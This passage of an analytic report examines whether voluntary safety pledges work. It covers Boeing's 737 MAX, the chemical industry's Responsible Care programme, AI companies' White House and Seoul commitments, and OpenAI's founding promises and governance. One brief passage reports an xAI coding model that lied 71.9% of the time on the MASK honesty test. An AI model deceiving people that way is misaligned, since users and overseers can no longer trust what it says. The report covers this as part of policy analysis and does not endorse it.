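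The dates help separate the two explanations. The deception Boeing admitted to began in November 2016, eight months after the company expanded MCAS. The deception helps explain why pilots knew nothing about the system, but it cannot explain why one sensor controlled it. Poor analysis, encouraged by schedule pressure and the training target, better explains that design. Drift best explains the period between the two crashes, when the FAA calculated a serious risk from a known fault and still allowed flights to continue.

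Outsiders should ask for different things depending on whether they are concerned about drift or concealment. A written standard that a company cannot quietly change makes drift easier to spot. This is also relevant to AI developers' revisions of their safety policies. Concealment is harder to counter because outsiders also need access to internal test results and to employees who can speak without fear.

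### Why flying is still so safe

Airlines and aircraft makers compete hard, and flying is extremely safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in *Airline safety* (2024) that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide from 2018 to 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. From 1968 to 1977, one died for every 350,000 boardings. Airbus faced the same competition as Boeing and also put new engines on an old aircraft, without a comparable disaster. Competition therefore helps explain why Boeing hurried but does not make such failures inevitable.

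One reason is that crashes are expensive. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the MAX crisis at nearly $19 billion. It had estimated that simulator training would cost $243.6 million, about 1.3% of that sum. Avoiding the training would therefore lose the company money on average if it raised the chance of such a crisis by more than 1.3 percentage points. Individual employees faced different incentives. Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for their work on Level B training, and gave the chief project engineer stock options after the first flight to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

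Criminal law added surprisingly little deterrence. The 2021 settlement came to $2.5 billion, but $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, the amount Boeing had expected to save on training. A penalty equal to the saving gives a company no reason to obey the law if it thinks it might escape detection.

In May 2024 prosecutors determined that Boeing had broken the settlement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company*. They later agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested more than $1.1 billion, PBS's *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution over 737 Max* reports. A judge dismissed the case in November 2025 despite disagreeing with prosecutors' decision to drop the charge, according to Wicho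 (2025), in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*.

Civil claims have continued. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) describes a $444.5 million fund for the victims' estates, an average of about $1.3 million for each person who died. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that a jury separately awarded $29 million to the family of one victim of the Ethiopian crash.

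Certification also makes flying safer, although it failed here. A manufacturer cannot sell an airliner in the United States based only on its own assurances, and Boeing created MCAS to meet an FAA handling standard. But the FAA relied heavily on Boeing's employees for information. In a later draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43% of respondents said the agency delegated too much certification work to industry.

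When certification misses a fault, accident investigators can still find it. Flight recorders preserve evidence, investigators publish their findings, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type. After the crashes, Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it used both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly. In January 2020, Boeing recommended simulator training for pilots, which it had spent years avoiding.

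Airlines are also better placed than most customers to punish an unsafe supplier. They know which aircraft crashed, and they lose money when regulators ground their fleets. Southwest reportedly lost $67,000 a day on each grounded MAX. Subsidiaries of Norwegian Air are suing Boeing for allegedly overstating the aircraft's safety, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*. But before the crashes, the airlines' interest in cheap training had pushed Boeing away from safety, much as drivers in New York rewarded garages for passing their cars.

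Most of this pressure depends on people seeing a crash and tracing its cause. AI developers would face less of it if their products caused harm that was gradual or hard to attribute. The aviation industry could also correct the MAX after 346 deaths, but the disaster that AI companies' leaders warned about in 2023 might leave nobody alive to make corrections.

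## Industry-wide pledges: chemical plants and AI companies

In 1989 American chemical firms promised, in a joint programme called Responsible Care, to do better on both accidents and routine pollution. When a plant explodes or leaks, everyone soon knows whose it was, but neighbours may never find out that small daily releases of poison made them ill. AI companies made joint promises of their own to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

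Economists have compared the chemical firms' promises with years of pollution records. Nobody has equivalent records for AI companies, so most checks on their promises rely on what the companies publish about themselves.

### The promise after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also damaged the reputation of chemical firms that had nothing to do with it. In the United States, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. When self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers, as Lenox pointed out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004). Each firm would therefore benefit if the industry became cleaner, but would prefer the others to pay for it.

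The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association, required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 practices. King and Lenox explained in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes specified what activities firms had to carry out, but not how much cleaner they had to become. The pollution code called for "ongoing" reductions in waste but set no amount, so a firm could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

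Each firm assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but never did, and competition law limited the other penalties it could impose. One of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

### Did members pollute less?

Larger American factories must report their toxic chemical releases to the government, whether or not they belong to a trade association. King and Lenox used these reports to study 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to chemicals that are dangerous in small amounts. A spill requires emergency action at one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so they counted a pound of arsenic 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated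 how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

The firms that joined tended to be large and well known, and they polluted more than similar firms that stayed out. In the following years, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. However, that estimate depended on the few firms that joined or left after the programme began. The safest conclusion is that members did not improve faster than other firms.

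The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. From 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted campaigners' and officials' attention to firms outside it, which would have spared polluting members some scrutiny.

Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because firms choose whether to join. The programme will look worse than it is if firms that find it hard to cut pollution join to get help, and better than it is if firms that were going to clean up anyway join to get credit. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this by using instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but do not otherwise affect the pollution at a particular plant.

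Gamper-Rabindran and Finger illustrated the idea in an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, with the chemical company Dow. Suppose local officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there. Dow then has more reason to join Responsible Care, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too. But that pressure gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so researchers can attribute any change at the Louisiana plant to membership. For firms with only one plant, they relied on other factors, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed.

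In a study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of reductions at that rate.

The method assumes that what happens at one plant does not affect the others. If Dow moved dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, the programme would look worse than it was. Spreading cleaner technology from one plant to the other would make it look better, so that could not explain the poor result. The size of the effect also depends on the details of the analysis. The earlier draft found increases in pollution intensity of 7% to 9%, and only in some of its analyses. Neither the draft nor the later paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

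Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members instead, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants.

This difference may arise because an accident stops production, injures the firm's own workers and puts its name in the news, while daily emissions mostly harm people outside the firm. A voluntary code may help firms do what is already in their interest, such as preventing accidents, but do little about harm that falls mostly on others.

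### When outsiders began to check

In 2002, the association announced that members would need certification from independent auditors. It told the Duke Chronicle that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no clear effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period.

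One reason may be that auditors checked whether a firm had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not whether it met a particular level of emissions. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, describes these certification requirements. A firm with modest goals could therefore pass if its paperwork was excellent.

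Another reason is that laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Non-members had to do most of the same things by then, so certification had less to add.

These results are a warning for AI policy, where many people expect outside audits to make up for weak promises. The companies that joined a White House accord in September 2026 are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). If those auditors only check that each company has a safety process, the chemical industry's experience suggests they will change little.

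### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangers, partly by having people attack them (red-teaming)
- share information about risks with governments and each other
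- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people identify AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- research the risks to society
- use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence that the company had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

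The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is odd because a reward scheme works better when people know about it.

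Some of the points were very easy to get. Eight companies did not make models that produce sound or images, so they received all four points for identifying such content automatically. That added 13 percentage points to each of their totals. The results for single questions also varied enormously:

| What the company promised | Companies that got the point |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 of 16 |
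| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with the government | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Test for every kind of risk listed | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Give its trust and safety teams real power | 2 (Google and Inflection) |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 (Anthropic) |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also how they advertise them. They all got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.

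### Disclosure is not conduct

The study scored companies on what they disclosed, so a company could score zero on a commitment it had kept. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that guarded its model weights carefully but kept the details secret would score zero for weight security, though it might have good security reasons for the secrecy. Companies earned points for describing a practice, regardless of how well it worked. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

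Wang and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that companies making public promises should be willing to show how they keep them. That is reasonable, and the approach gives companies an easy way to improve their scores. But it also makes the 53% a poor estimate of the share of promises the companies kept, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

The score also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models just as thoroughly without a commitment. The chemical studies compared members with non-members over many years, starting before the programme began. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and they had no scores from before 2023.

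The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company could have released one as capable as GPT-4 without being bound by the pledges. Other parts were too vague to break, such as the commitment to "generally" advance privacy and protect children, since almost any large company does something about both. By the standard set out at the start, many of the pledges were stated intentions rather than commitments.

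### A deadline in Seoul

Sixteen companies made a more precise promise at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each would publish a frontier safety framework, a policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards, before the next summit in February 2025. Each company had to describe in its framework the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

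Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs as the deadline arrived. Elon Musk's xAI released a draft that month, but it was mostly placeholders, and a fuller version came six months late, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks breaches and changes in AI companies' safety policies.

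xAI's fuller framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise over the timing of its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had made the model available to the public in March 2025 and published a first, short report about three weeks later. The company said that it was honouring its commitments and had labelled the first version experimental. Millions of people could use the model in the meantime, so the label made no difference to the risk. But the Seoul text did not require a report on the day of release, so Google could defend the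 delay without admitting a breach.

A similar argument followed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new safety evaluations after any material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said Google had done more tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

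OpenAI also had a dispute that month over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

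Gallagher writes as a critic, and some of the companies' readings of their rules may be what they originally meant. But each of the three companies wrote its own rule and then decided what it meant while a finished model was waiting for release. The biologists in 1977 at least needed the NIH to certify a vector before they could use it.

### Grades from outside

The most recent broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, which eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports as 2.66 out of 4. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

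No company got above a C- for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that surpasses humans. Fortune (2025) had reported only Ds and Fs in that category the previous December. This could be slight progress, but each reviewer decides how to weigh the evidence, so small changes in grades may mean little.

Unlike Wang and colleagues' scores, these grades measure companies against a standard of good practice, not against their own promises. DeepSeek could therefore fail without having signed anything at Seoul. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases because of what competitors might do. It urged Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai to publish full safety frameworks. Both had signed at Seoul (Z.ai as Zhipu), and their deadline had passed more than a year earlier.

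The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, so it is not neutral, and several of its reviewers share its concern. Four companies, including all three that failed, did not answer its survey, so their grades may partly reflect missing information. Mistral told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights and let customers add safety controls to suit their own needs. This is a fair point about some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has no full framework.

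### Who signs, and who can punish

In the chemical industry, firms with worse records were more likely to join the pledge. Among AI companies, those that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 later scored 69% on average for disclosure, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. This gap is weak evidence that safer companies signed first, because the July group included most of the largest developers, which publish more in general, and disclosure is a doubtful measure of safety.

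A pledge can also hide poor performance even if it doesn't attract the worst companies. King and Lenox compare a shared code to a smoke screen. Without the code, each firm would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. When every firm signs the same code, outsiders can't use those responses to tell careful firms from careless ones. This matters more for AI than for chemicals, because outsiders can't look up an AI developer's record in a public database.

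American nuclear power companies did better with self-regulation. Their association inspected members' plants and twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox note that the industry also had fewer firms, and that regulation limited competition between them. AI has few frontier developers too, but they compete fiercely, and in 2023 and 2024 no American regulator could order one to stop because it had broken a pledge. Effective programmes usually combine outside pressure with impartial checks, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. Responsible Care added such checks in 2005, but its auditors could not punish pollution.

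### Can a pledge become a law?

Supporters of voluntary pledges reasonably reply that a pledge can become the basis for a law. Companies try out a practice, legislators see that it is feasible and require it, and courts can then enforce it. The White House commitments were explicitly meant to last until regulation replaced them.

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report serious safety incidents to the state, according to the California Legislature's summary. The law also protects employees who report dangers. A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. If it changes the framework, it must publish the new version and explain why, which makes it much easier to see when its commitments shift.

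California's SB 53 has weaknesses similar to those of the pledges. The state has no systematic way to verify compliance, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out, so it will rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. Anthropic was reportedly earning nearly $20 billion a year by early 2026, a rate at which it would take in $1 million in about half an hour.

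Companies also still write the rules they have to follow. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document that Gallagher considers much thinner than its voluntary framework. A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less, so turning pledges into law could make them more reliable but also weaker.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring audits and banning the deployment of some dangerous models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, ambitious bills also failed in other states, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The pledges may have made these laws possible,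 but legislators seem to have been unwilling to require more than the companies had pledged. The companies' lobbying could explain the same pattern.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is more hopeful. It regards SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws later, and reports that the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. It also calls for California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The history of Responsible Care gives this view some support, since three-quarters of what the programme had asked for became law, although that took 14 years.

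The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and the code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they are meeting those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires companies to give the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time they put a model on the market, a rule that would have settled the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

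The code also has a stronger penalty behind it. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or about $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. Meta refused to sign the code, which would have given it a convenient way to comply, but it must still obey the Act. The European Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how firmly it will use that power.

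The prospect of enforcement does seem to have had an effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that these frameworks sometimes lacked measurable limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. Four of the five companies had meanwhile weakened their promises to pause.

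## OpenAI's founding promises

OpenAI made promises about its own conduct years before it signed any pledge with its competitors. When Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it in December 2015, it was a nonprofit laboratory with nothing to sell. By 2026 it had about 4,500 employees and annual revenue of roughly $50 billion, and some of its early promises had become far more expensive to keep.

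### A laboratory with no need for profit

OpenAI (2015) announced that it would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its founders argued that having no financial obligations would help them focus on doing good. They also wanted there to be a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests when human-level AI came within reach. Donors had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years.

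This forecast was soon out of date. By 2017 the founders were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted to control it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. The following March, OpenAI (2019) said it would need to invest billions of dollars, mostly because the most impressive AI systems also used the most computing power. It created a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money and offer employees a stake.

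OpenAI added two protections for its mission. The first was that the nonprofit's board would control the company. Board members with a financial stake had to be in the minority, and they could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The second was that the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. If a $10 million investment grew to $5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit $4 billion.

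The 2015 statement described an aim and ruled nothing out, so it was a stated intention rather than a commitment. Still, a company that needs billions from investors does need to generate a financial return, and the cap only limited the size of that return. OpenAI said it could not pursue its mission without the money. The founders may well have been sincere in 2015 and changed their minds when they learned how much money they would need. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list of inconsistent statements compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts OpenAI's claim that being a nonprofit kept it accountable to humanity with Altman's later talk of becoming a for-profit company. This contrast can show that OpenAI changed course, but it can't explain the reasons for the change.

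Critics have also tracked the wording of OpenAI's mission. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company had removed the word "safely". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compared the versions year by year and found no mention of safety in the one for 2024. But the deletion is weak evidence of a new policy, because the sentence that remained, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, closely matches the mission OpenAI had published in 2018.

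The wording of OpenAI's founding statement has also changed. In December 2015, *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) and *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) both quoted OpenAI as wanting AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". By June 2026, "safely" was missing from that sentence on OpenAI's page, which still carried its 2015 date. The edit may be innocent, but someone who read only that page would not have known about it.

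### The board that dismissed Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board tried to use its control. Its six members were Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Toner had just co-written the CSET study of costly signals. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They did not need permission from anyone, including Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion.

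| Group | Formal power over the decision | What it could do in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit board | Could appoint and dismiss the chief executive | Very little if the staff left |
| Employees | None | Resign together |
| Microsoft | None, and no seat on the board | Hire the staff and give them computing power |
| Other investors | None | Pull out of a planned purchase of employees' shares |

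Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and then to colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them also stood to gain from the planned share sale, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had lost their board seats.

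The board could dismiss Altman but could not keep him from returning. If it had refused to reinstate him, much of the work would probably have moved to Microsoft, where no charity would have controlled it. OpenAI's employees could withhold almost everything the company needed, unlike the atomic scientists who petitioned Truman in 1945, who had little left to withhold.

These events are weaker evidence about safety than they first appear. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. The board also gave so little explanation that employees may have been rejecting a decision they didn't understand rather than the mission. Toner and McCauley argued more broadly in 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. The episode supports at least the narrower claim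 that legal control gives a board little power if the staff would rather leave than accept its decisions. Outsiders could have seen part of this problem in 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would offer startup-like equity to attract employees.

### A new structure and a lawsuit

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would give up control. Twelve former employees objected in a court brief, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit, questioned the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

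That October the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public benefit as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, and Microsoft received 27%. By 2026 their stakes had fallen to 22.5% and 23.3%. The cap on returns ended, so an investor whose $10 million grew to $5 billion would now keep all of it.

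Under the October 2025 terms, the Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, whatever the size of its stake. Its safety committee can order the company to hold back a model. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. These powers are substantial, but almost the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, so the Foundation's directors would mostly be overruling themselves. The staff could also still threaten to leave, as they did in 2023.

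Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of breaching a charitable trust. He had given the nonprofit $38 million, and his lawyers argued that the for-profit business had reduced it to a shell. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had given the money without conditions, that he had himself supported a for-profit arm, and that he was trying to harm a competitor of his own company, xAI. They also said OpenAI had to restructure to afford to compete with Google DeepMind, as The Decoder (2026) reports. By 2026, OpenAI's lawyers were citing competitive pressure to justify giving up the freedom from financial pressure that the company had presented as an advantage in 2015.

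On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The jurors answered questions only about timing, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. Musk's lawyers announced an appeal. The antitrust claims also remained unresolved, according to SFist (2026). *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) described a possible second phase of the trial on those claims.

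The verdict shows why a promise is hard to enforce when the change is gradual. The first steps may look too small to sue over, and by the time the whole change is obvious, the deadline for challenging those steps may have passed. It is also unclear who may sue. OpenAI (2025) argued that there was no charitable trust for Musk to enforce, and OpenAI (2026) noted in a later filing that the court had already ruled that he could not seek remedies on the nonprofit's behalf. This leaves much of the enforcement to the two attorneys general, who can choose not to act.

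### A promise to help a safer rival

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without enough time for safety precautions. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

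In the two-lab example, a developer that valued a careful rival's success almost as highly as its own would be careful whatever the rival did. The Charter described such a developer. A year later, OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation even if its investors received nothing. It then had around 100 employees and no significant commercial products, so it would have given up relatively little by merging.

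OpenAI did not say who would decide whether the conditions had been met, so in practice it would have to judge for itself whether the rival shared its values, took safety seriously, was likely enough to succeed and would do so first. The words "typical" and "might" also let OpenAI accept the 50% figure and still decide that the promise did not apply. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, which it would negotiate when it had the most to lose.

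Suppose OpenAI gives a careful rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and gives itself 65%. The rival has passed the numerical trigger, but OpenAI expects to finish first and so keeps competing. The rival may also expect to finish first. The promise would therefore have the least effect when two developers are almost level, which is when the danger is greatest in several of the race models.

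Nothing has clearly tested the promise yet. OpenAI came closest in November 2023, when its board reportedly approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and Amodei declined. This was not a clear test because the board needed a new chief executive and nobody was suggesting that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the cap on returns and the promise to step aside as two ways the company's structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. The cap ended in 2025. The promise does not appear in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new set of principles published in April 2026, and *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

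Altman wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This could involve far more developers than the Charter's promise, but he stated it only as an expectation and did not specify what would trigger it. Altman also argued against letting a few companies control superintelligence. That would be a principled reason to drop a promise to unite behind the leading project, though he did not give it as one. In the same post, he promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not mention that the Charter's promise was missing.

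The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but that month OpenAI (2026) said in its policy agenda that the five new principles guided its work. An outsider therefore could not tell whether the promise was still in force.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike said at the time that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

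The promise was smaller than a quick reading suggests. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. Its promise to the safety team would then have been 20 units in total, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company was using 500 units a year by 2026, the safety team's 5 would be 1% of that. Although the promise contained a number, outsiders could not calculate how much computing power OpenAI had promised, because it did not publish the amount it had secured.

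Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune (2024) then reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had received far less computing power than promised. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups, and Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

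OpenAI had one technical defence, which was that only ten months of the four years had passed and it had promised the computing power to the effort rather than to a particular team. An even pace would have given the team about 4% of the July 2023 total by then, and OpenAI could have made up any shortfall later. But it had not published a schedule, and disbanding the team made later delivery even harder to trace.

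The evidence suggests that OpenAI fell short of its pledge, although it comes mostly from insiders, some of whom may have been unhappy with the company. The pledge brought OpenAI goodwill and attracted researchers immediately, but the company had to fulfil it month by month, as the safety team competed with products for the same chips. In the CSET study's terms, this was an instalment cost. Such a commitment can signal sincerity only if outsiders can see whether the company is keeping it.

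### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its frontier safety framework. In April 2025 the company added an escape clause to it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first:

- confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed
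- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The clause has a reasonable defence. A developer that promises to keep expensive safeguards whatever its rivals do may not be believed, and may not survive if it keeps the promise. Stating the exception in advance is more honest than abandoning the safeguards without warning, and doing so publicly would at least alert regulators.

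The conditions are less demanding than they look. Once a rival's dangerous system is on the market, OpenAI could argue that a second one adds little to the overall risk, so the third condition may be easiest to meet when the danger is already greatest. Under the last condition, the minimum level of safeguards falls with the rival's standards. If several developers adopt similar clauses, one careless release could give all of them a reason to lower their safeguards. OpenAI also did not promise to strengthen its safeguards when a rival strengthened its own.

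OpenAI's update to its Preparedness Framework ended mandatory testing for the risk that a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was among the framework's critics, according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's analysis, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to the most dangerous level of capability.

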